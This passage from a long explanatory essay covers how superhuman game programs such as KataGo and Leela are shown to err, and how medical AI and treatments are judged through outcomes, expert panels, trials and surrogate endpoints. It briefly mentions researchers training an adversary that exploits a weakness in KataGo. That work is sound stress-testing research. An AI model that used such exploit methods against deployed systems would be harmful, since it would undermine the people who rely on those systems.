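On square Chomp boards, the program made no mistakes in the games that Kong and colleagues examined. Square boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then mirrors each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. This method no longer works if the board gains or loses a row, and the program had apparently not learned anything more general.

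These results show that AlphaZero's method doesn't guarantee perfect play, but they are weak evidence about the best programs. Kong and colleagues trained their own relatively small programs and didn't test them against strong humans. The Connect Four solver gives quicker wins a higher score, so some of the "errors" may only have delayed a win, though others turned won positions into drawn or lost ones.

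#### KataGo in the endgame

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested a Go program that is certainly superhuman. Late in a game, a move in one of the remaining fights may not affect the others. An exact solver can then analyse each fight separately and combine the results, which is far quicker than searching the whole board.

One test used 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a tiny mistake loses. With 100 search visits, KataGo chose a winning move in 73.6% of them. It did much better on positions further along in the solutions, where there were usually more winning moves. When KataGo played White against the solver from 120 of these easier positions, it won 109 games. The solver won all 120 when the sides were reversed.

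More search didn't reliably help KataGo. In one puzzle, it found a winning move with a small search and then switched to a losing one when it searched further. In another, the only winning move was at K1, but KataGo never chose it, even after 200,000 visits. It estimated White's chance of winning at 30–34% when the true figure was 100%.

The network in these tests had an Elo rating of about 13,500, on a scale based only on games between versions of KataGo. The puzzles show that even at that high rating, it still had a fair amount to learn.

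KataGo can make these errors and still be better than any human, since that requires only that it make fewer or smaller mistakes than people do. The puzzles are also unusually demanding, because most games between a human and KataGo don't come down to half a point. The errors matter more when people use KataGo to judge individual moves, such as move 37.

Exact solutions cover only a small part of Go, and nearly every position in a normal game still has none. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 solved problems about whether a group of stones can survive on the full-size board. The solvers save work by ignoring parts of the board that can't affect the group.

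### Errors that show without an answer key

A tester can sometimes prove that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win without getting through. Fluri and colleagues call such tests consistency checks. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the program's answers violate that relation.

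Chess offers several such relations. They tested four of them on Leela Chess Zero, a free program that uses AlphaZero's method, with 400 search steps per position:

- Turning or reflecting the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and no castling.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces, and whose turn it is, gives an equivalent position.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it should leave the evaluation the same.
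- Playing the best move should also leave the evaluation about the same.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
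| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | less than 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero. The turned boards had a higher failure rate, but they came from randomly generated positions without pawns. Such positions are rare in real games, so that rate exaggerates how often the problem would affect play.

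With eight times as much search, Leela failed one-seventh to one-third as often. But a program that looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. As with KataGo, the measured failure rate depended heavily on whether someone was looking for failures.

KataGo's estimate in the trap fails a similar check. If KataGo really had a 91% chance of winning at move 248 and then played well, no reply should have brought that chance below 1%. Anyone watching the estimates could have seen that something was wrong, even without understanding the position, but by then it was too late to save the stones.

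These checks can't show that a program is right, since one that called every chess position a draw would pass all four. A failed check also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. But the checks work where no result is available. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, to decide whether suspects should get bail. In some cases it denied bail, then granted it when the researchers added a crime to the suspect's record. We can tell that these answers are inconsistent without knowing the right decision.

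### Were the experts needed after all?

Asking experts about a program's moves may not reveal the weaknesses its record hides. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited its weakness. Testers established that weakness by counting games won under the rules. They exposed the endgame mistakes with an exact solver and Leela's inconsistencies with simple logic. In all these cases, they corrected an impression left by earlier results without relying on anybody's opinion of the moves.

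Experts were still useful for explaining the results. Pelrine came to understand the trap well enough to use it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed that the network judged groups of stones by a local method that failed on large loops, and that the network's design might be the reason. Tseng and colleagues tested the second idea by training a transformer, which was vulnerable to the same trap.

The reply is weaker as a guarantee for the future. Training the second adversary would have taken a single graphics processor 2,223 days, or about six years. It also required a fixed copy of KataGo that the adversary could beat any number of times without harming anyone. Exact solvers are available for only a few kinds of position. Where testers can neither train such an adversary nor use a solver, a system with a very good record could still have a serious weakness that nobody has found.

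A program that has won 1,000 games out of 1,000 probably loses fewer than 0.4% of its games against similar opponents. That limit doesn't apply to an opponent who has studied the program and is trying something new, however many more games of the same kind the program wins.

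## Three views on judging medical AI

Testers exposed KataGo's weakness by counting wins, and the rules of Go determine who won. A hospital deciding whether to trust an AI system's advice has no measure as clear, and researchers disagree about what to use instead. Some want to train and test medical AI on real patients' outcomes. Others think the pooled judgement of doctors is the best guide available. A third group accepts neither as proof and wants prospective studies, in which people use the system and researchers follow what happens to the patients.

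### Learning from what happened to patients

Kaul and Khurshid compare today's medical AI with medicine before the 1990s. Too many decisions then rested on the opinions of individual experts, and too many trials measured things like blood chemistry instead of whether patients lived longer. Evidence-based medicine set out to correct both faults. They think AI developers are repeating them, because a machine that learns from experts' answers also learns their errors. They want medical AI to eventually help write clinical guidelines, which it can't do if it learns only from existing ones.

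Doctors in the United States typically spend as long in residency as in medical school, and during those years they see what treatments do to patients. Language models learn medicine mostly from publications, guidelines and exam questions. Of the general-purpose medical models that Kaul and Khurshid surveyed, only small ones that learned from health records alone were trained on treatments paired with their results.

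Testing has the same gap. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of them nominally about treatment. Of those 789, 702 scored answers against guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks that relied on real outcomes.

Official documents can also lead to wrong reference answers. In one published case, a 28-year-old woman was hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Her doctors found a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis and gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. The drug's US label doesn't discuss this use, because labels cover only approved uses. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and ran it through an existing benchmark's automated checks, in which Google's Gemini model verifies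 answers against drug labels. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer.

Given the case report as well, Gemini chose the right answer, that the drug was effective with low certainty. It still chose "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. So the fault lay mainly in the text Gemini had to treat as the truth. However, one recovery is weak evidence that a drug works. Pharmacists also checked the questions in the real benchmark, so they might have caught this one.

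#### Doctors' errors in testing for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used outcomes to look for mistakes that doctors' own decisions could not reveal. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. A blocked artery in the heart can feel much like acid reflux, so doctors must decide whom to test. One test is a stress test, which makes the heart work harder. The other is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and can open a blockage with a stent, a metal tube. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests in 2.9% of visits.

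Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm on part of the records to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. They then applied it to patients it hadn't seen. They used its predictions to pick out groups in which doctors might have made mistakes, then checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming the predictions were right.

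Doctors tested many people who had little to gain. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% among the tenth with the highest. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which looks acceptable by the usual American standards, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

It was harder to show that doctors had missed people who needed a test, since an untested patient has no test result. The algorithm's predictions weren't enough to show this because doctors had information that the algorithm lacked. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added heart tracings (ECGs) for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients.

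They therefore looked at the 30 days after each visit. Under widely used rules, doctors should consider testing when the risk of death or serious heart trouble in that period is above 2%. The rate was 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups of untested patients, who made up about 1% of all those untested. Among high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, it was still 4.3%. Doctors order this cheap test at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble, so its absence suggests that they had missed the danger, rather than recognised it and thought these patients too frail to treat.

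Better evidence came from the staff rota. Some shifts tested more patients than others, though their patients were otherwise much alike. Averaged over all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. For the highest-risk fifth, arriving on one of the highest-testing shifts rather than one of the lowest cut deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This comparison is about as close as hospital records come to replaying a game position with a different move. It holds only if the shift affected survival through testing alone, and it doesn't cover patients whom no shift would have tested.

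The doctors' decisions also looked too simple. The model that best predicted whom they would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. An AI system scored by its agreement with these doctors would have lost marks each time it flagged a patient they had overlooked.

The study supports using outcomes to find errors, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would improve care, because no doctor acted on its predictions. The 2% threshold is also a professional judgement. The comparison between shifts doesn't depend on that threshold, which is one reason to give it more weight.

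#### Knee X-rays scored against pain

In 2021 the same two researchers and three colleagues published a study of knee arthritis that used patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades. The standard grading scale is decades old and came from studies of white British people. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside it that the grades don't measure.

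The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people. If Black patients' extra pain came from damage visible on the X-rays, a good measure of that damage should account for some of the difference in pain between them and other patients.

| Measure of severity used | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained |
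|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Neural network | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it wasn't simply recognising a patient's race. The mix of patients in the training data mattered too. Networks trained on a diverse group explained, on average, 4.9 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while one trained on the same number of X-rays, none from Black patients, explained 2.3 times as much.

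A network trained to match the radiologists' grades would probably have missed what they missed, like the machine in the earlier example that copied every expert answer. Replacing the grade with the actual network's measure would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%.

Still, the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the X-rays it used. It also predicted only who was in pain, so the study doesn't provide the kind of data Kaul and Khurshid are asking for, such as who had less pain after surgery.

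### Relying on pooled clinical judgement

The case for relying on doctors begins with how medicine differs from games. Programmers can write down the rules of chess and Go, so a program can practise against a million simulated opponents. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, points out that nobody can simulate heart disease this way, because the result depends on unpredictable physiology and on choices such as whether the patient takes up smoking. Medicine also has no agreed score, since one patient will accept muscle pain from a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to reduce the risk of a stroke, and another won't.

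Doctors often have to treat patients before there is a good study to guide them. Weisenthal's example is a young, otherwise healthy patient with high cholesterol. Doctors can still draw on experience, knowledge of how the body works and trials in other kinds of patient. So a label that a panel of doctors agrees on reflects a good deal of evidence about outcomes, interpreted by people who know something about where it applies. Kaul and Khurshid concede that a majority opinion usually has a lower average error than an individual doctor's, and that people must be the final judges of qualities such as empathy.

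Researchers pool expert judgement in several ways. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) mentions the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) compared AI diagnoses from 360 medical dialogues with those of several physicians, and scored the AI relative to how much the physicians disagreed with one another. The best models were at least as consistent with the panel as the physicians were. As in the earlier examples, this agreement doesn't show that the models or the physicians were right.

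*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used questions that doctors had asked at work, and matched each one with physician graders who knew the topic. Its results suggest that tools built for clinical work can substantially outperform general-purpose models when the test resembles that work. A drawback of matching is that the graders best able to check the facts may be worse at judging whether an answer is useful in practice.

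Grading an AI's answers has an advantage over counting how many match the doctors' answers, because a grader can approve an answer that no doctor on the panel would have thought of. But the grader has to recognise that the answer is good, and experts can fail to do this. Commentators who saw AlphaGo's move 37 at first took it for a mistake.

#### Where panels are weak

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses the GPT-4.1 model to score answers against criteria written by clinicians. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid re-examined 5,105 cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 had each judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66% of them.

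Suppose GPT-4.1 and the clinicians were right whenever all three agreed. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in every other case, it was 66% accurate and the clinicians averaged 88%. If it was right in every other case, it was 100% accurate and the clinicians averaged 79%. The agreement figures are the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4.1 was much worse or much better than the clinicians.

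Clinicians may also behave differently when grading than when treating patients. Kaul and Khurshid studied a later version of HealthBench for professionals and traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time in practice. Perhaps graders defer to documents and leave out what they have learned from experience. But some doctors depart from guidelines because they don't know them, so the difference doesn't prove that the criteria are worse than normal practice.

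Kaul and Khurshid use one case to show what a guideline can miss. An 87-year-old woman was taking diltiazem for her heart, and it made her legs swell. She was also taking furosemide for the swelling, but it worsened her low potassium. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which treated both the heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites medical literature, recommended more furosemide in a plan it described as guideline-directed. Because Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, it doesn't show how often this happens.

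In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting scores separately for cases where experts agree and cases where they disagree. They applied this to about 200,000 German mammogram readings, in which a third doctor decided whenever the first two disagreed. In those disputed cases, a label picked at random from the three doctors' labels matches the final one two times in three, whatever the mammogram shows, so scores are a poor measure of skill. Separate reporting makes panels more trustworthy on clear cases, but a machine that is better than doctors would mostly outperform them on cases where doctors disagree or are all wrong.

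#### Imitation and the treatment problem

Weisenthal's objection goes further. Suppose a treatment rule, π, gives the probability of each treatment T for a patient with characteristics X. The best rule is

π* = the rule that maximises E[U(T, X)],

where U is how well things turn out by the patient's own values, and E means the average result if doctors used the rule. A machine trained to imitate doctors looks for something else:

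π̂ = the rule that minimises KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is what doctors currently do and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second formula doesn't contain U. If someone went through the records and replaced every good result with a bad one, imitation would still produce exactly the same machine. And if doctors in some community prescribed statins by cholesterol level alone, the machine would learn to do so too, whether or not the drug prevented heart attacks in those patients.

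A developer can combine the two aims by maximising

E[U(T, X)] − λ × (distance between π and π̂).

The number λ sets the penalty for departing from normal practice. AlphaGo's search also combined imitation with results, but those results came from games with known winners. In medicine, the developer needs another source for U, because imitating medical notes won't provide it.

This is a strong objection to training by imitation. It is weaker against grading by physicians, who can consider a patient's likely outcome. Weisenthal also thinks some imitation is sensible in medicine, because departing from standard practice can cause problems, and calls using language models to learn treatment from health records a "moonshot".

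### Insisting on prospective studies

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that benchmarks should be used to find promising systems but never to justify putting one into clinical use. They write that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients or doctors. In another version of their abstract, *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, they add that many systems that were accurate on past data failed in practice. If so, good results on historical records aren't enough to justify clinical use either. But the same evidence raises a problem for their proposal, since a hospital that used benchmarks as a filter might reject a system that scored modestly but would have helped.

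*RISED* (2026) proposes a more explicit filter, with specific metrics and default thresholds for testers to apply before a system goes into use. The results are meant to inform an early live evaluation, not replace it.

The best argument for prospective studies is that the people using a model affect the result. Ram (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, cites a study in which performance was 61 percentage points lower when patients used language models as medical assistants than in evaluation. Ram blames the tests' unstated assumptions. A written test case lists the relevant symptoms, for example, but a worried patient may leave one out or misunderstand the reply.

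Doctors can also misuse good advice. *CardioBench* (2026), a cardiology benchmark based on real-world data, states that its results don't support letting any of the tested models act alone. It calls for prospective studies of how clinicians and models perform together, including whether clinicians catch the model's errors or trust it too readily. Records made before a hospital had the system can't show this.

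The demand is large. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), the US regulator has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, and many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled evaluations. Developers may also replace a model before a long study of it ends. A study of doctors using a system measures the doctors and the system together. If patients do better, the system's advice might have been good, or the system might have made the doctors check their work. The study doesn't show which, just as winning a game doesn't show which moves won it.

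In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues propose a less expensive approach, using real clinical data to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. When they tried this on popular benchmarks, they found significant gaps. A benchmark that passed would deserve more trust, though it still couldn't show how people would use the system. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) similarly recommends treating benchmarks as diagnostic instruments and reporting separate scores for different abilities instead of one average.

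### Where the views part

These positions are closer than they first appear. *CardioBench* and the study of point-of-care questions both call for later research to measure patient outcomes, and Kaul and Khurshid would still use human opinion to evaluate diagnosis and other intermediate tasks. They still disagree, mostly about three practical matters.

The case for judging medical AI by outcomes is strong when results arrive soon enough and often enough to learn from. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see many of the missed heart attacks within 30 days, and they had records of nearly a quarter of a million visits to one hospital. For statins, Weisenthal imagines engineers looking ten years ahead in the records. When results take that long, a panel of doctors may be the only judge available in time.

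Another question is whether records can show what a different decision would have done. The heart-attack study could address this because patients met one shift or another by chance. Usually doctors choose a treatment for reasons that also affect how the patient fares, and Weisenthal stresses that the data alone can't show whether the records include all those reasons. If every doctor follows the same guideline, the records may contain no examples of the alternative. Kaul and Khurshid propose training the machine mainly on records, but testing whether it can predict the results of completed randomised trials. This is a sensible check, but it covers only treatments tested in trials, and trials mostly measure the average effect on a group.

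The hardest disagreement is over what researchers may try on patients. A chatbot company can vary its answers at random and keep what works, because a poor answer usually does little harm. A doctor can't prescribe statins at random except within a trial. Weisenthal calls this "an ethical, not a technological, barrier", and it also limits prospective studies of AI. The obvious safeguard is to let doctors overrule any advice they think is wrong. That protects patients from the AI's mistakes, but researchers then can't find out what would have happened when doctors overruled correct advice, just as a similar rule might have prevented AlphaGo from playing move 37.

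## Slow and noisy outcomes in medicine

Even if researchers could try any treatment, they would need a lot of patients to find out which was best, because most patients would fare the same whichever they received. Suppose 10% of people with some illness die within a year under the usual treatment and 9% under a better one. If the better treatment harms nobody, out of every 100 patients, 90 survive with either treatment, 9 die with either, and one survives only with the better one.

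One patient's result is therefore almost no evidence about the decision. A patient is only 91/90 times as likely to survive with the better treatment as with the usual one. By comparison, if we know that one of two players scores 75% against the other, but not which, the winner of a single game is three times as likely to be the stronger player as the weaker one, ignoring draws. A game tests a player on dozens of moves, and small advantages add up, whereas a patient's result may test only one decision and is also affected by everything else that happens in the patient's body. The result may also take years to arrive, and by then other doctors will have made decisions too.

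### How many patients a trial needs

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only through luck and treatment. To compare two death rates, p₁ and p₂, they need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. For a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, the terms are as follows:

- p₁ − p₂ is the difference they want to detect, here 0.01. As with chess programs, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.
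- p(1 − p) measures how much luck affects one patient's result. It is 0.09 for the first group and 0.0819 for the second, or 0.1719 in total.
- 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce. If the treatments were equally good, luck would produce a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. Researchers call a difference that large statistically significant.
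- 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if deaths really do fall from 10% to 9%. For that, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.

A trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that lowers the death rate from 10% to 9%, saving one life for every 100 patients. Researchers would expect 1,350 deaths with the usual treatment and 1,215 with the better one. Luck typically shifts that difference of 135 by about 48, and researchers would need a difference of about 95 to call the result significant. Raising that 80% to 90% takes about 18,000 patients in each group.

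| Deaths, usual treatment | Deaths, better treatment | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 55,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 148,000 |

Stockfish's developers also need tens of thousands of games to detect a small gain, but many computers can play them at once. In training, AlphaGo Zero played 27,000 games about every 24 minutes. A trial that enrolled 500 patients a month would take four and a half years to reach 27,000, then another year to follow the last of them. Adding hospitals could speed up enrolment but not shorten the year of follow-up.

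### The Swedish mammography trial

Cancer screening is especially hard to test because most people screened are healthy. A trial designed to measure cancer deaths commonly needs tens or even hundreds of thousands of people and one to two decades of follow-up, according to *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025). By the end of the trial, the technology may be obsolete, which is a serious problem for AI.

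A large Swedish trial called MASAI therefore measured an outcome that can be observed sooner. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the readers detect cancers.

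The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

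Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without in a group of about 53,000 women. Chance alone would typically shift that difference of 11 by about 13.

The trial was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI did not make interval cancers more than 20% more common, rather than to show that AI was better. The 95% interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI passed narrowly. The result was still useful because the AI group needed far less of the radiologists' time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, puts the reduction in reading workload at 44%.

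#### Why finding more cancers may not save lives

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise without anyone being better off. According to the position paper, screening caught 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, which is about 75 extra cancers in a group of this size. If all 75 had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 78%.

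If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 75. They fell by about 11, and by only about 33 even at the optimistic end of the 95% interval. So most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after two years or never. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused trouble, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery.

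The position paper argues that the extra cancers mostly mattered, because most were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, 75 against 89. This makes a real benefit plausible. However, finding a dangerous cancer sooner helps only if earlier treatment works better. Suppose a woman would have learned of her cancer at 63 and died of it at 68. If screening finds it at 60 and she still dies at 68, she survives eight years after diagnosis instead of five but lives no longer.

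Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* described the MASAI trial as the first to show that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. That overstates the result, because the outcome closest to patients' health did not differ significantly between the groups, and the trial was much too small to compare deaths. If 4 women in 1,000 would die of breast cancer over ten years and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 370,000 women in each group to detect the difference with 80% power, seven times as many as in each MASAI group.

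### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. For example, interval cancers can stand in for deaths from breast cancer, and blood pressure for strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller. In the screening trials simulated in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, counting advanced cancers gave a 76% chance of a significant result, compared with 37% for counting deaths.

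In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming set two conditions for a valid surrogate. It must be strongly correlated with the outcome that matters, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's effect on that outcome. Many measurements meet only the first condition. For example, grey hair is correlated with a higher risk of dying soon, but colouring it doesn't reduce that risk.

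A surrogate can also fail when it is on the path to the disease, because the treatment may have other effects. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives the example of fluoride, which increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but also increased fractures. Hormone therapy after menopause improved the levels of fats in women's blood, but heart attacks rose.

The best check on a surrogate is to collect past trials that measured both it and the outcome, and see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. DeMets and colleagues accept blood pressure as a surrogate for drugs that lower it, based on evidence of this kind, but they warn that a surrogate that works for one class of drug may fail for another. Such evidence is often missing. Wonder reports in *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic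 chronic disease treatments* (2024) that researchers led by Joshua Wallach at Emory University looked for it for 37 surrogates that the US drug regulator lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. They found no meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of several trials) for 22 of them.

Cancer screening has better evidence. Rebolj and colleagues compared screening's effect on late-stage cancers with its effect on deaths across 57 trials. The correlation was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This gives some reason to expect that if a way of reading mammograms reduces late-stage cancers, it would also reduce deaths. But most of the breast trials compared screening with no screening, rather than two ways of reading the same images, and MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, not late-stage ones.

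Detecting more cancers is a weaker surrogate. NHS-Galleri, an English trial with more than 142,000 volunteers, evaluated a blood test for many cancers. Adding the test to normal screening found four times as many cancers as normal screening alone, but people who had the test were diagnosed with stage 3 or 4 cancer as often as people who did not. Stage 4 cancers alone fell by at least 20% in the second and third years, and the researchers hope this will save lives. The geneticist Richard Houlston told Pulse that when a trial misses its main goal, secondary findings are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit".

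An earlier trial of ovarian screening found fewer stage 4 cancers but no fall in deaths from ovarian cancer. People often cite this as proof that cancer stage is a poor surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* disagrees, because a trial has less power to detect a fall in deaths than a fall in late-stage cancers. A single trial therefore can't show whether stage is a poor surrogate or the trial missed a real fall in deaths by chance.

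### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many cardiologists trusted a surrogate outcome, the suppression of extra heartbeats, that proved disastrously wrong. People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These patients are about four times as likely to die as those without the extra beats, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills. So it seemed that a drug that suppressed them would save lives.

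Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed extra heartbeats very well. By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other, according to manufacturers' estimates quoted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). Earlier trials of similar drugs had not shown a reduction in deaths. But most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, according to the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, so doctors could reasonably think the question was still open.

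Experts disagreed more than the prescriptions suggested. In a survey, about half of the American cardiologists who replied said they gave drugs for irregular heartbeats to patients like those in the trial. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Bennett Holman's history of the episode. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. But the drug companies and the US regulator held a conference on what evidence should be required to approve the drugs, and most of the speakers favoured counting extra beats over counting deaths. According to Holman, this conference and the marketing that followed made a disputed theory look settled.

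#### How the trial worked

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded a trial to count deaths among heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats that caused few or no symptoms. Enrollment began in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients.

Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial. The researchers then randomly gave each of them either the drug that had worked or an identical-looking placebo. So the surrogate had already improved in every patient in the main trial.

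The researchers had planned to test only whether the drugs reduced deaths. An independent monitoring board met before the first patient enrolled and added a limit for harm.

In September 1988 the board looked at early results with the two groups under code names. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board didn't ask which group was taking the drugs, because 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial. It was the group with 19 deaths. When staff later checked the clinics for unreported deaths, the September count rose to 10 in the first group and 22 in the second. The corrected figures would not have crossed the board's limit for harm, though the original ones would have.

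By the spring of 1989 there was little doubt that encainide and flecainide increased deaths, and in April the board recommended stopping both drugs. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking either drug had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). DeMets and Friedman give the final count, which includes a few late reports and the patients whom doctors revived after their hearts had stopped.

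| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiac arrest from an irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |
| Of these, revived | 7 | 1 |

The trial of moricizine continued because its results so far slightly favoured the drug. The researchers also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, when previously everyone had taken a drug. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly, and the board stopped that part of the trial too, in 1991.

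#### Why doctors had not noticed

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that about 95% of the patients on placebo were alive after a year, compared with 90% of those on a drug. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect two deaths in a year with the drugs and one without. But even without the drugs, the doctor would have a 26% chance of seeing two or more deaths. Meanwhile, the patients' heart tracings kept suggesting that the treatment worked.

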